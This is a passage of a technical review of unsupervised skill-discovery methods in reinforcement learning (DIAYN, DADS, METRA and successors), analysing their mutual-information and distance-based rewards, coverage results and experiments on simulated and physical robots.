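Raising the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct skill from chance to one half adds 3.22 nats per step, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.1. After that, the mutual-information reward can't increase. Suppose the discriminator recognises a slow run with probability 0.99. Learning to run twice as fast would add at most 0.01 nats per step, and might reduce the reward if the faster run looked more like another skill.

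With a fixed set of skills, DIAYN therefore stops rewarding improvement once all of them are perfectly recognisable. A designer can raise the reward ceiling by adding skills, but going from 50 to 100 adds only 0.69 nats. The entropy term may still reward change, but it rewards randomness, not proficiency. The ceiling also takes time to reach. When Eysenbach and colleagues trained 20 skills on a simulated two-legged runner, the entropy soon levelled off while recognition kept improving throughout training.

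Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a small case in which an agent can get the highest possible DIAYN score without learning anything about its environment. From the starting state, one action leads to a state that reveals an unknown fact about the environment. Two other actions lead to states that reveal nothing and serve only as labels. With two skills, the highest possible score is log 2 for recognition plus the entropy weight times log 3 for random action. The agent gets this score if each skill goes to its own label and then acts randomly. One skill can look up the fact instead without lowering the score, but if both did, they would end in the same state and couldn't be told apart. The best sets of skills therefore look up the fact at most half the time. The proof applies to the objective's exact optimum and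 doesn't establish what a trained agent would do.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (September 2026), a paper on characters that a person can control, describes the mutual-information objective as "largely satisfied" once the skills are distinguishable, with no preference for meaningful movement over arbitrary movement. It therefore adds a reward from competitive games to supply that preference.

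### How far randomness pushes skills apart

Mutual information doesn't measure how large the differences between skills are, so DIAYN relies on random actions to make them larger. A skill that acts randomly reaches a wider range of states, so it must stay farther from other skills if the discriminator is always to tell them apart. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this with an agent that controlled the direction and forward speed of a point in a box. When the weight on action entropy was small, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large areas unexplored. A larger weight made the skills visit more varied states, but an even larger one made them hard to tell apart.

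"Diversity Is All You Need" also analyses a grid of N by N cells with two skills and four possible moves. If one skill wanders over the top half and the other over the bottom half, the skill can always be identified from the cell, so the mutual information between skills and cells is log 2, the maximum. The calculation assumes that each skill's visits match its long-run distribution, which holds if episodes are infinitely long.

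"Diversity Is All You Need" calls the even partition the "unique optimum" in its main text, but its appendix proves less. Without the entropy term, the partition is one of many optima, since two skills that each sit in a different corner also score log 2. With the entropy term, the partition is only close to optimal, because each skill has to avoid crossing into the other half and so can't act completely at random along the border. On an N by N grid, this puts its score log(4)/(2N) nats below the highest conceivable score. The gap is 0.09 nats on an 8 by 8 grid and shrinks as the grid grows.

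Long borders between skills reduce the reward more than short ones. DIAYN therefore tends to make sensible divisions without anyone specifying them, such as dividing an oblong room across its shorter side or putting a boundary between skills at a doorway.

The entropy term also favors two skills that each roam half of an 8 by 8 grid over two that sit in corners. An agent in a corner can stay there by choosing at random between the two moves that push it into a wall, which gives an action entropy of 0.69 nats, compared with 1.30 for a roaming skill. But at the weight of 0.1 used in the robot experiments, roaming adds only 0.06 nats more per step than sitting in a corner, while being recognizable adds up to 0.69. This weak incentive to spread out helps explain why DIAYN's coverage can be poor.

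### What the agents learned

In the simplest experiment, an agent started in the centre of a square and could move directly in any direction. The six skills it learned moved away from one another. On two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and getting an underpowered car up a hill, some skills solved the task in different ways without having received its reward. Some balanced the pole at different places along the track, for example, while others swung back and forth.

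The main tests used three simulated bodies. The half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip, and to fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths, though never in a straight line. *One After Another* (2022) reports "lackluster" results for the ant from a separate implementation, and attributes much of this to showing the ant's paths on a very large map.

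The half-cheetah learned to run under DIAYN because running is one way to make a skill distinctive. Falling onto its nose is another, because few other skills produce that state, so the discriminator can recognise it easily, and a fall doesn't end the episode. If the discriminator gives both skills a probability of 0.9, both earn 3.81 nats per step.

To see how useful the skills were, Eysenbach and colleagues scored each skill with the benchmark's usual reward for moving forwards. Some hopper skills scored at least 1,000, while algorithms trained on that reward typically score 1,000 to 3,000. But a hopper can also reach 1,000 by just standing for the whole episode, so these scores are weaker evidence of hopping than they appear. On the ant, doing nothing scores about 1,000, and no learned skill beat that. They also compared DIAYN with VIME, which trains one policy with an exploration bonus.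 Some DIAYN skills did much better at running, jumping and moving away from the start, although this compares the best skills in a set with a single policy.

### Using the skills

A fairer test of usefulness is whether the skills help with a later task. For each of the three bodies, Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill that scored best on the benchmark and trained its network further with the task reward. This network learned faster than one that started from random weights. They didn't count the steps spent on learning the skills, assuming that this practice is easy to get or that many tasks can reuse it, so the result doesn't show that the method needs less experience in total.

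The second use was hierarchical control, in which a new policy learns to choose among the finished skills. The half-cheetah's controller picked a skill every 10 steps on a course with hurdles 25 centimetres high. The ant had to visit five waypoints in order, with one point of reward for each and none in between, and its controller picked a skill every 100 steps. DIAYN outperformed VIME and two standard algorithms without skills on both tasks. It did better still on the ant task when the discriminator received only the position of the body's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where they took the ant.

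Imitation needs no further training. The agent is given the states that an expert passed through, but not the expert's actions. It multiplies q(z|s) over all the states to find the skill most likely to have produced them, then runs that skill, which can react to disturbances, unlike a replay of the expert's actions. The half-cheetah imitated standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but failed to imitate a handstand.

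The method can only select from the skills the agent already has, so it fails if none of them resembles what the expert did. A handstand would probably have been as recognisable as a face-plant and earned about as much, but the reward gives the agent no incentive to add one when its skills are already distinct. In a larger test with 600 expert runs, imitation was closer with 50 skills than with five. It was also closer with a fixed distribution over skills than with a learned one, and slightly closer with more random policies. However, the experts were agents that Eysenbach and colleagues had trained with DIAYN from another random seed, so they behaved in ways that DIAYN tends to find.

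### Why the agent stays alive

Because the skill distribution p(z) is uniform, the term −log p(z) in the reward is the same for every skill and state. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* therefore treats it as unnecessary unless the distribution is uneven. This is right if every episode has the same length, because adding a constant to each step's reward then doesn't change how policies compare, but it is wrong if the agent's behaviour can end an episode early, as when the hopper falls.

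Suppose the discriminator gives the correct one of 50 skills a probability of 0.9 at every step, and ignore the discount that algorithms usually apply to later rewards:

| Reward per step | Total after 10 steps | Total after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| log q(z\|s) − log p(z) | 38 | 3,807 |
| log q(z\|s) | −1 | −105 |

The constant makes a longer episode earn more total reward. Without it, the agent would receive a small negative reward at every step and would do best by ending the episode at once. Eysenbach and colleagues keep the constant partly for this reason, writing that it makes the reward always non-negative, provided that the discriminator does better than chance, and that this encourages the agent to stay alive.

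Belikov notes that mutual information is never negative on average, but its value for a single pair of outcomes can be. DIAYN therefore gives a negative reward for a state that usually belongs to another skill. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* that DIAYN shares variational intrinsic control's bias against exploring, so an unfamiliar state may also give a negative reward. The agent has the strongest incentive to continue in states where its skill is already recognisable.

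The agent's tendency to prolong an episode comes from the sign of the reward, which the designer chooses to suit the task, rather than from a drive to survive. Removing a constant from the reward can reverse this behaviour without changing the mutual information between skills and states in any given set of runs. Eysenbach and colleagues mention removing it for the car on the hill, where reaching the top ends the episode and sooner is better.

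"Diversity Is All You Need" offers a second justification, which connects survival with recognizing skills. If the episode didn't end but continued forever in a state where all the agent's sensors had broken, the discriminator could do no better than chance, and the reward, including the constant, would be zero at every step. Ending the episode and giving no reward afterwards is equivalent. On this view, the agent avoids ending the episode because its skills would then make no difference, much as Mohamed and Rezende's agents avoided lava.

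This gives the constant a reasonable interpretation, but the agent never observes that its skills have stopped mattering. The designer assumes they have by setting all later rewards to zero. That assumption may be false for a fallen hopper, since one lying on its front is easy to distinguish from one lying on its back. The incentive also didn't work for every skill, because some trained hoppers fell over immediately and missed nearly all the reward they could have earned by staying upright and recognisable.

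## How DADS rewards predictable effects

DIAYN's discriminator infers which skill probably produced a given state. This distinguishes the skills but doesn't predict where a skill would take the agent next. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DADS, a method that trains a model to make this prediction. DADS rewards the agent when the prediction is accurate and the other skills would have led somewhere else.

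In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and plans with those predictions. A single model of everything a four-legged robot can do with its joints is hard to learn, and it is unreliable in states that training did not cover. A model of one gait is much easier to learn. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked for skills whose outcomes are easy to predict.

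### The other form of mutual information

Let s be the current state, s′ the next one and z the skill. DADS maximizes

$$I(s';z\mid s) = H(s'\mid s) - H(s'\mid s,z)$$

The agent earns the most reward when its skills together can lead from s to many next states but each skill leads to a predictable one. DIAYN's form of mutual information requires a discriminator, whereas this form requires a model q(s′|s,z) that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill. Sharma and colleagues call this model the skill dynamics. It does not include the agent's actions, because the policy chooses them.

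Unlike DIAYN, which rewards a skill for the states it visits, DADS rewards it for the changes it makes. A skill that wanders at random within its own half of a room can earn the full reward under DIAYN, because every position there identifies the skill. DADS gives this skill less reward because the direction of its next step is hard to predict.

The ideal reward for one step is log q(s′|s,z) − log p(s′|s), where p(s′|s) is the probability of that step averaged over all the skills. That average is unknown, so DADS estimates it from L alternative skills drawn at random:

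$$r = \log \frac{q(s'\mid s,z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s'\mid s,z_i)}, \qquad z_i \sim p(z)$$

Suppose the model gave the state that followed a probability of 0.8 under the skill in use, and 0.1 on average under the sampled skills. The ratio is 8 and the reward is log 8, about 2.08 nats. Other cases work out as follows:

| What happened | Probability under the skill in use | Average under the sampled skills | Reward in nats |
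|---|---|---|---|
| The skill did what only it would do | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.08 |
| The robot stood still, as it does under every skill | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The robot thrashed about, as it does under every skill | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The skill did what other skills usually do | 0.1 | 0.4 | −1.39 |

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a skill and follow it for a whole episode, until the batch is large enough (2,000 steps for the simulated ant).
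2. Adjust q so that it gives higher probability to the next states that actually followed.
3. Compute r for every step, using 500 sampled alternatives if the code is continuous, or all the skills if there is a fixed number of them.
4. Update the policy to raise r, with a bonus for random actions as in DIAYN.

A continuous code is a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The main experiments used two numbers for the ant and five for a simulated humanoid. Nearby codes came to produce similar movements. The ant's direction of travel changed smoothly with the code, so a user can blend two skills by choosing a code between theirs.

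### An estimate in place of a bound

Earlier methods maximized a lower bound on mutual information. The numerator in DADS gives such a bound, but approximating the denominator with samples invalidates it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the inequality then "goes the wrong way", so the reward can overestimate the agent's control.

The exact denominator would weight each alternative skill by how likely it is to be running in the current state, but DADS samples skills as if they were all equally likely in every state. If the ant is galloping in a way that only one skill produces, the current state already identifies the skill. The next state adds no information about it, so the exact mutual information for that step is zero. The sampled formula instead compares the gallop with what the model predicts the other skills would do from the same state. If those skills have never reached that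 state, the reward depends on predictions for combinations of state and skill that were missing from the model's training data.

Sharma and colleagues defend the approximation by arguing that a walking skill should be usable from any state. They also tried drawing a new skill at every step, which would make the approximation more accurate, but the agent then learned little that was useful.

### Planning with skills

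After training, the skill dynamics can forecast the result of a sequence of skills, so the agent can take on a new task without further learning. An engineer supplies a reward for the task, such as closeness to a goal, and a planner does the rest:

1. Draw a set of candidate plans, each a short sequence of skill codes.
2. Predict where each plan would lead by feeding every predicted state back into the model.
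3. Score each plan with the task reward.
4. Shift the distribution of plans towards the ones that scored well, giving each a weight proportional to exp(10 × score), and draw again.
5. Run the first skill of the resulting plan, then start over from wherever the robot now is.

When the task reward was informative at every step, the planner evaluated 50 candidate plans, each a single skill held for ten steps, and refined them ten times. When the agent got a reward only at the goal, it had to plan further ahead, so each plan contained four skills of 25 steps. To plan 100 steps ahead, the planner chose four skills instead of 100 sets of joint commands.

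When a model bases each prediction on its previous one, errors usually accumulate. For the ant, the error in predicted position grew more slowly than the distance travelled when the model had to predict only position. This is partly because the reward had selected skills whose effects the model could predict.

### What the simulated robots learned

With DADS, the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards with several gaits, the ant learned to walk in many directions, and the humanoid, which falls easily, learned to walk stably. The half-cheetah had also learned to flip under DIAYN, but DADS discourages flips because the landing is hard to predict. The ant rarely turned over either.

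Sharma and colleagues compared the two methods on the ant by running each skill repeatedly and measuring how far its paths spread relative to the distance covered. The paths of DADS skills spread much less. A planner needs this consistency because a skill that ends somewhere different each time is of little use as a step in a longer route.

"Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills" then set the ant goals up to 15 metres away along each axis, and measured its average distance from the goal over 200 steps as a fraction of the starting distance. The results are in charts, so the rankings are clearer than the margins. The planner did better than a leading model-based method that predicts the effects of single actions, even when that method had trained on the test goal. Planning over continuous skills also did better than planning over 20 separate ones.

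The DADS paper tested whether the planner or the skills accounted for its results by replacing the planner with a controller that learned by trial and error which skill to run for the next ten steps. With DADS skills, the controller did about as well as the planner but needed 200,000 extra steps per goal. With DIAYN skills, it failed to navigate. This suggests that the skills made the difference, although Eysenbach and colleagues' own controller used DIAYN skills successfully on a waypoint course. That controller ran each skill for 100 steps instead of ten, and each group was testing its own method against a rival's or a baseline.

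The last comparison was between the DADS planner and an agent trained directly to reach goals within 10 metres along each axis. With a reward for closeness to the goal, the agent performed about as well as the planner inside that range but got sharply worse outside it, while the planner got worse only gradually out to 30 metres. With a reward only on arrival, the agent could not navigate at all, but the planner did nearly as well as before up to about 20 metres.

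### Telling the agent which coordinates matter

All of these navigation results depend on the researchers choosing which part of the ant's state to use. Sharma and colleagues had the skill dynamics predict only the ant's x and y position, so skills could earn reward only by moving the ant across the floor in different ways. They gave DIAYN's discriminator the same restriction, and DIAYN's skills were not competitive without it. DADS skills learned without the restriction followed more variable paths.

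*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) trained several methods on the ant with access to the full state, and found that all but one of the earlier methods learned to hold static postures instead of walking. Postures can satisfy the formula because, from any given position, one skill predictably settles into a crouch and another stretches a leg, so the skills can be told apart even though the ant doesn't go anywhere.

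The way DADS measures differences does not prevent this, because Sharma and colleagues rescale the observed changes to a standard size before the model predicts them. If every skill moved the robot twice as far, the reward would stay about the same.

### On physical robots

The first hardware trial trained DADS directly on physical robots. The original DADS discarded its experience after each round of updates and needed 16 million steps to learn on the simulated ant. In *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahn and colleagues (2020) kept past experience in a buffer, recomputed its rewards with the latest model, and gave more weight to actions the current policy would still take. These changes made learning up to four times as efficient in simulation.

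Two D'Kitty robots, small quadrupeds with 12 motors, then trained in a walled area four metres square, where cameras tracked their positions. Training took 20 hours over three days and used about 300,000 steps. The robots learned to stay upright within the first hour. For several hours they moved at random, and the reward stayed low. A regular gait appeared after five or six hours, and by 16 hours the robots could move reliably in different directions.

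Using skills drawn at random, a robot then travelled an average of 2.17 metres in ten seconds and fell in one run out of 20. With the planner, it could also walk to a goal, though the evidence is a set of example paths.

The robots had no task reward, but they had a lot of human help. The skill dynamics predicted only x and y coordinates, and an episode ended if the robot tilted by more than about 25 degrees, which encouraged it to stay upright. People set fallen robots back on their feet, tightened screws and replaced motors. As the robots became better at walking, they ran out of space, so Sharma and colleagues shortened the episodes from 200 steps to 60, which began to harm learning. They stopped training while the reward was still rising.

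*Divide, Discover, Deploy* describes those skills as relatively simple, with undesirable artifacts in the motion. It also notes that few studies of skill discovery use a real robot. Later studies that did mostly trained the policy in simulation, with hand-written rewards added to keep the movements safe, and then copied it to the robot.

For example, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, trained a larger quadruped called ANYmal with extra reward terms, including ones for saving energy, moving smoothly and keeping the body level. Their skill code sets both the direction and the speed of travel. Without further training, the real robot walked to two targets in succession and stopped at each. They report that varied skills also emerge without the extra terms, which make the movements smoother and protect the hardware.

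*Divide, Discover, Deploy* used a related ANYmal robot and added a "style" reward that favoured a steady stance. With this reward, unwanted thigh contact fell from 4.04% to 0.03% of simulated steps. The skills transferred to the real robot, and an operator could combine them, such as by making it crouch while turning. But when the designers added a box to the simulation and rewarded control over the box's position, the robot seldom learned to walk up to the box before pushing it, and often pushed it by colliding with it.

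Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, returned to a DIAYN-style reward but used three discriminators instead of one. The first takes the robot's linear and angular velocity as input, the second its tilt, and the third its joint positions and speeds. Each predicts which of 100 skills is running, and the reward is the average of their log-probabilities plus the usual constant, ln 100. A skill therefore earns the maximum of 4.6 nats only if it can be recognised from each of the three inputs separately.

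They compared this design with single discriminators, measuring what share of the range of velocities and tilts the skills covered:

| What the discriminator saw | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Velocity | 42.9% |
| Velocity and tilt | 49.6% |
| Velocity, tilt and joints | 22.2% |
| The same information, split among three discriminators | 58.7% |

The single discriminator with the most information had the fastest-rising reward but the worst coverage, because most of its skills were motionless poses with different joint angles. Cui and colleagues advertise an 18.3% improvement, which is a relative gain. The absolute gain was about nine percentage points, from 49.6% to 58.7%. They scored each dimension separately, so the figure doesn't show how many combinations of speed and tilt the robot reached.

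The total reward also includes six hand-written penalties, for vertical velocity, rolling and pitching, motor torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action, and collisions. A collision subtracts 1 from the reward. The penalty for vertical movement is twice the square of the vertical velocity, so as written, rising or falling at one metre per second subtracts 2, almost half the maximum reward for being recognisable. Jumping could make a skill very distinctive, but these weights discourage it. Cui and colleagues deployed the skills on a real Unitree A1, a quadruped with 12 motors, and describe them as reliable, but give no measurements from that test.

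### Anticipation and mastery

Anticipating the effects of one's own behaviour is a large part of what White called competence. DIAYN's agents did not learn to predict these effects, so they needed more training or an expert's example to put their skills to use. DADS adds a model that predicts the effects and a planner that uses the predictions to reach goals the agent never trained on, which is stronger evidence of mastery than a set of distinguishable habits.

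During training, DADS uses the forecasts from its skill dynamics only to compute the reward, and the policy does not use them to choose actions. The agent is therefore rewarded for being predictable but not for using predictions. Planning begins when an engineer supplies a task.

An agent can also become more predictable by avoiding difficult actions. A gymnast practises a somersault until she knows how she will land. Under DADS, a somersault with a reliable landing could earn as much reward as a steady run, but a clumsy attempt earns less, so training tends to drop the somersault before the agent has mastered it.

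## Why distinguishable skills can leave the world unexplored

Agents trained on mutual information also neglect places that are easy to reach but far away. Suppose an agent in a ten-by-ten room of cells has four skills that it uses equally often. If each skill stops in a different cell of a two-by-two block, an observer who sees the final cell always knows which skill was running, so the mutual information between skill and final cell is log 4, or 1.39 nats. It is the same if the skills stop in the four corners of the room, because mutual information depends on how well the final cell identifies the skill, not on how far away or hard to reach that cell is.

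Letting each skill roam over more cells makes no difference either. Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures*, compare two sets of four skills in a grid maze. In one set each skill occupies a single cell, and in the other each divides its time equally between two cells of its own. The second set visits twice as many cells, but both score log 4. The same calculation for the 100-cell room, in nats, gives:

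| What the four skills do | Cells visited | H(S) | H(S\|Z) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in four adjacent cells | 4 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Stop in the four corners | 4 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Each roam two cells of their own | 8 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Each roam a quarter of the room | 100 | 4.61 | 3.22 | 1.39 |

Roaming makes the outcomes more varied overall, but it makes each skill less predictable by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. DIAYN's bonus for random actions weakly favours roaming. The objective therefore gives an agent little or no reason to improve its coverage, the share of the reachable states that its skills visit.

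### Known places pay better than new ones

Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explore, Discover and Learn* that training favours places the agent already knows. If the objective were merely indifferent to distance, some agents would still spread out by luck. Gregor and colleagues had noticed the penalty on unfamiliar states in 2016, and Campos and colleagues derived it for both forms of mutual information.

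With N skills and a discriminator that is exact for every state the agent has visited, the agent can earn a reward of up to log N in a familiar state. It earns nothing in a new state if the discriminator rates every skill as equally likely there.

Methods that predict states from skills, as DADS does, have the same problem. In a new state, the predicted probability is close to zero under every skill, so the ratio that sets the reward is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Adding a "none of these" class to the discriminator for unfamiliar states would make the problem worse, because the probability of the correct skill would approach zero there and the reward would fall without limit.

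Real networks don't treat new states this neatly. In one experiment by Campos and colleagues, the discriminator extended its division of the familiar area into parts of the maze that no skill had entered. A skill could have gone there without any penalty, but it had no reason to, because it already earned the maximum reward once it entered its own region. The low reward for novelty is therefore only part of the explanation.

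### Exploring before choosing the skills

*Explore, Discover and Learn* keeps the mutual-information objective but changes how the agent optimizes it. Earlier methods estimate the overall distribution of states, p(s), from wherever the current skills happen to go. Campos and colleagues fix p(s) in advance, in three stages:

1. Explore: collect states from all over the environment, using either a separate exploration policy or an oracle, which can supply any valid state on request.
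2. Discover: train an autoencoder on those states. Its encoder assigns each state to one of N codes, and its decoder predicts which states belong to each code.
3. Learn: train the policy with the reward log q(s|z), where q is the decoder, so that each skill goes to the states assigned to its code.

By the third stage every skill has a destination, and the reward no longer changes as the agent learns.

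Campos and colleagues tested the method in two-dimensional mazes, with ten skills and 50 steps per episode. The agent observed its position but not the walls. They compared the method with two simplified baselines, one for each form of mutual information. In a five-by-five maze, neither baseline produced a skill that reached the right-hand side, while the new method's skills spread across the whole maze. In a corridor 12 units long, moving the start from the centre to the left completely changed the baselines' skills, but the new method's skills stayed nearly the same.

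The hardest maze had several rooms joined by narrow openings. Most of the competing methods' skills divided up the first room, and none went beyond the places that an untrained, random policy already visited. The exploration policy that had worked in the simpler mazes failed in this one. The new method's skills covered much more of the maze, but only because an oracle supplied the states, so the agent never had to find the distant rooms itself. The decoder measures straight-line distance, so a skill could also get stuck behind a wall near its target, and Campos and colleagues added a separate technique to free it.

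These results are drawings of paths, without measurements of coverage. The two baselines also differ from the published methods. One resembles DIAYN with the weight on its entropy bonus set to zero, and the other predicts states, whereas DADS predicts changes of state. The drawings clearly show the failure that the analysis predicts, but they don't show how badly DIAYN and DADS would have done in the same mazes.

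The improvement in coverage comes from the fixed distribution of states, which the designer or the exploration policy provides. Maximizing mutual information only divides those states among the skills. If the second stage received only states from the first room, it would divide that room into ten parts, and the mutual information could still reach log 10. Campos and colleagues deliberately sampled states only from the right side of a tree-shaped maze, and the agent learned skills only for that side.

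Another approach is to explore from where the agent's existing skills end. In *Direct then Diffuse* (Kamienny, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2021), each skill heads for a particular region and then wanders around it. The agent joins these skills into a growing tree, so it can start exploring from places that are hard to reach by random movement. Kamienny and colleagues report that these skills solve tasks with rare rewards better than existing methods do.

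### METRA pays for distance

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) replaces mutual information with a quantity that depends on distance. Mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual distribution of state-skill pairs, p(s,z), and the distribution that would result from shuffling the skill labels, p(s)p(z). This divergence depends only on probabilities, so once two skills' outcomes no longer overlap, moving them farther apart does not increase the mutual information.

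METRA compares the same two distributions using the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution were a pile of earth, this distance would be the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. When applied to states and skills, it is called the Wasserstein dependency measure, and it grows as the states reached by different skills get farther apart.

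This requires a definition of distance between states. Earlier methods, including the one in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, used the straight-line distance between the numbers that describe two states. That works when the numbers are coordinates but has little meaning when they are pixel values, because a change of lighting can alter more pixels than a walk across the room. METRA uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to the other. For example, two adjacent cells with a wall between them may be 20 steps apart.

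Calculating all these distances would be impractical. Park and colleagues instead derive a simpler objective, in which a neural network φ places every state on a map with a few dimensions, and each skill z is a direction on that map. The reward for a step from s to s′ is

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z \qquad \text{with} \qquad \|\phi(s') - \phi(s)\| \leq 1$$

The agent's reward for each step is how far it moves across the map in its skill's direction. Training adjusts both φ and the policy to increase this reward, and without the constraint it could do so just by stretching the map. The constraint limits each step in the environment to at most one unit on the map. Two states k steps apart are therefore at most k units apart on the map, so states that are far apart on the map are always many steps apart in the environment.

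In the 100-cell room, suppose that the map's coordinates are a cell's column and row, and that the four skills point diagonally towards the corners. METRA's average reward for a whole episode is then 0.71 if the skills stop in four adjacent cells and 6.36, nine times as high, if they stop in the corners. Mutual information is the same in both cases. If each skill ended in a random cell of its own quarter, METRA's average reward would be 3.54, even though the four skills would cover the room. METRA rewards travelling far, so any coverage is a by-product of skills setting off in different directions.

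DIAYN rewards a skill for every step it spends in a recognisable place, even if it never moves. METRA gives no reward for standing still, and its rewards for walking away and back sum to zero. It also gives little reward for static postures. A simulated ant can move a leg into almost any position in a few steps, but crossing the floor takes far longer, so a map with only two dimensions yields more reward if it represents the floor. Park and colleagues found that the two dimensions matched the ant's x and y position, whereas Sharma and colleagues had to specify those coordinates for DADS.

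### What METRA's agents learned

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on simulated robots. In the most difficult tests, a quadruped and a humanoid had to learn from 64-by-64-pixel camera images, with no information about their joints or position. Only METRA's agents learned to travel in varied directions there, and DIAYN failed to explore either environment. Park and colleagues did not run DADS in these tests because predicting the whole next image would have taken too much computation. They also coloured the floor so that an agent could work out its location from the image, which is a substantial hint about what to learn.

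The map also let the agents reach goals without further training. An agent finds its current state and the goal on the map, then runs the skill that points from its current state to the goal. METRA did best on all five goal-reaching tests, which included sending the ant to random points up to 50 units away along each axis.

Park and colleagues report coverage in charts. Le Tolguenec and colleagues tabulate coverage for several methods, including METRA, on three mazes and three robot tasks. They gave each skill-learning method six skills and measured coverage as a percentage of the highest coverage any run achieved in that environment. The table also includes their own method, LEADS, and random network distillation, which rewards novelty without learning skills.

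| Environment | Novelty alone | DIAYN | METRA | LEADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 76.6 | 81.4 | 92.8 | 100.0 |
| U-shaped maze | 39.6 | 55.0 | 78.0 | 96.0 |
| Hard maze | 30.8 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 90.8 |
| Robot arm | 17.6 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| Robot finger turning an object | 21.3 | 53.8 | 80.0 | 81.6 |
| Robot arm with a sliding puck | 21.6 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 91.3 |

METRA covered clearly more than DIAYN in the U-shaped maze and with the robot finger, but it had no advantage in the two robot-arm tasks. Its lead was much smaller than in the image-based tests. The developers of a competing method produced these results, which are averages of five runs, and the six skills they used may be too few for METRA. Park and colleagues usually ran it with a continuous range of directions or with 16 or more separate skills.

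LEADS rewards skills for reaching states that the agent has rarely visited. It learns a successor state measure, which estimates how likely a skill is to reach one state after starting from another. In each round of training, LEADS uses this measure to choose a target for each skill. A good target is a state that the skill can already reach, that earlier versions of the skills seldom visited, and that the other skills are unlikely to reach now. Training then makes the skill more likely to go there. Le Tolguenec and colleagues acknowledge that choosing targets this way gives up the guarantee that the agent is maximizing a lower bound on mutual information.

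### A defence of mutual information

In *Can a MISL Fly?*, Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) accept METRA's results but dispute the explanation, arguing that METRA largely fits within mutual information skill learning (MISL). Benjamin Eysenbach, one of Zheng's co-authors, and Sergey Levine, one of Park's, both co-wrote DIAYN.

Zheng and colleagues first question whether METRA enforces its own constraint. The theory limits every step on the map to one unit, but METRA uses a single penalty weight for all steps, so they conclude that it limits only the average squared length. In a trained ant, that average was 0.9884 over 10,000 steps, and individual steps varied around it. If Zheng and colleagues are right, METRA isn't maximizing the Wasserstein measure. But METRA's published algorithm also caps the credit for a short step at 0.001, so short steps can hardly compensate for long ones. They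 leave the cap out of their analysis because it is so small, but a smaller cap makes the limit on individual steps stricter, so this part of their argument is weak.

Their second argument is stronger. They start from a known lower bound on the mutual information between a skill and a step:

$$I(S,S';Z) \geq \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, e^{(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^\top z'}\Big]$$

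The first term is METRA's reward. The second compares the same step with randomly drawn skills z′ and subtracts more the better the step fits them. Training on such a bound is called contrastive learning, because the model learns to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. Zheng and colleagues show that for short steps the second term is close to the squared length of the step divided by 2d, where d is the number of dimensions. This has the same form as METRA's penalty on long steps. The approximation is good even for a step of one unit on a two-dimensional map, where it gives 0.25 and the exact value is 0.236.

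A map trained to maximize this bound should therefore resemble METRA's. To check this, Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's training objective for the map with the contrastive bound, and the ant's coverage did not fall. This result supports their account of the map whether or not METRA enforces its constraint on each step.

METRA trains the policy on only the first term of the bound, and Zheng and colleagues call the omitted second term "anti-exploration". Including that term would give diminishing returns for distance. On a two-dimensional map, a one-unit step in the skill's direction would earn 1 without the second term and 0.76 with it, while a four-unit step would earn 4 without it and only 1.58 with it.

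Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to design a simpler method, contrastive successor features. It learns the map from the contrastive bound and trains the policy on the first term alone. It also predicts the agent's total future movement along each dimension of the map. Combining these predictions, called successor features, with a skill's direction gives the reward the agent can expect.

They tested the method on METRA's five environments and one more, with ten runs each. It performed about as well as METRA on most tasks, with each method ahead on some, and it beat DIAYN, DADS and two other mutual-information methods in most settings. On the goal-reaching test, METRA did slightly better with the humanoid, while all the methods did about equally well with the half-cheetah. Most of these comparisons are in charts, so the exact size of the differences is harder to tell than the rankings.

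In the most informative test, Zheng and colleagues undid the change they had borrowed from METRA by putting the second term back into the policy's reward. Trained on this full mutual-information bound, the ant failed to discover skills. Performance also collapsed when they replaced the formula based on movement across the map with other ways of scoring a step against a skill. These results support much of what Park and colleagues had claimed. Mutual information works well for learning the map, but the policy still needs a reward for moving a long way across it, and both methods calculate that reward with the same formula.

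In two methods from 2026, designers also had to supply what distinguishability leaves out. Cui and colleagues used three discriminators, which improved coverage because a pose that differed only in its joint angles could no longer earn the full reward. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery* relies on competitive games.

### Far is easier to reward than hard

Rewarding temporal distance encourages an agent to go far, but temporal distance doesn't measure difficulty. It counts the steps on the quickest route and leaves out the practice needed to learn that route. A somersault takes about a second whether the gymnast needed a week or a year to master it. METRA would reward it as no more than a second's worth of movement, which is less than it could give for a short walk.

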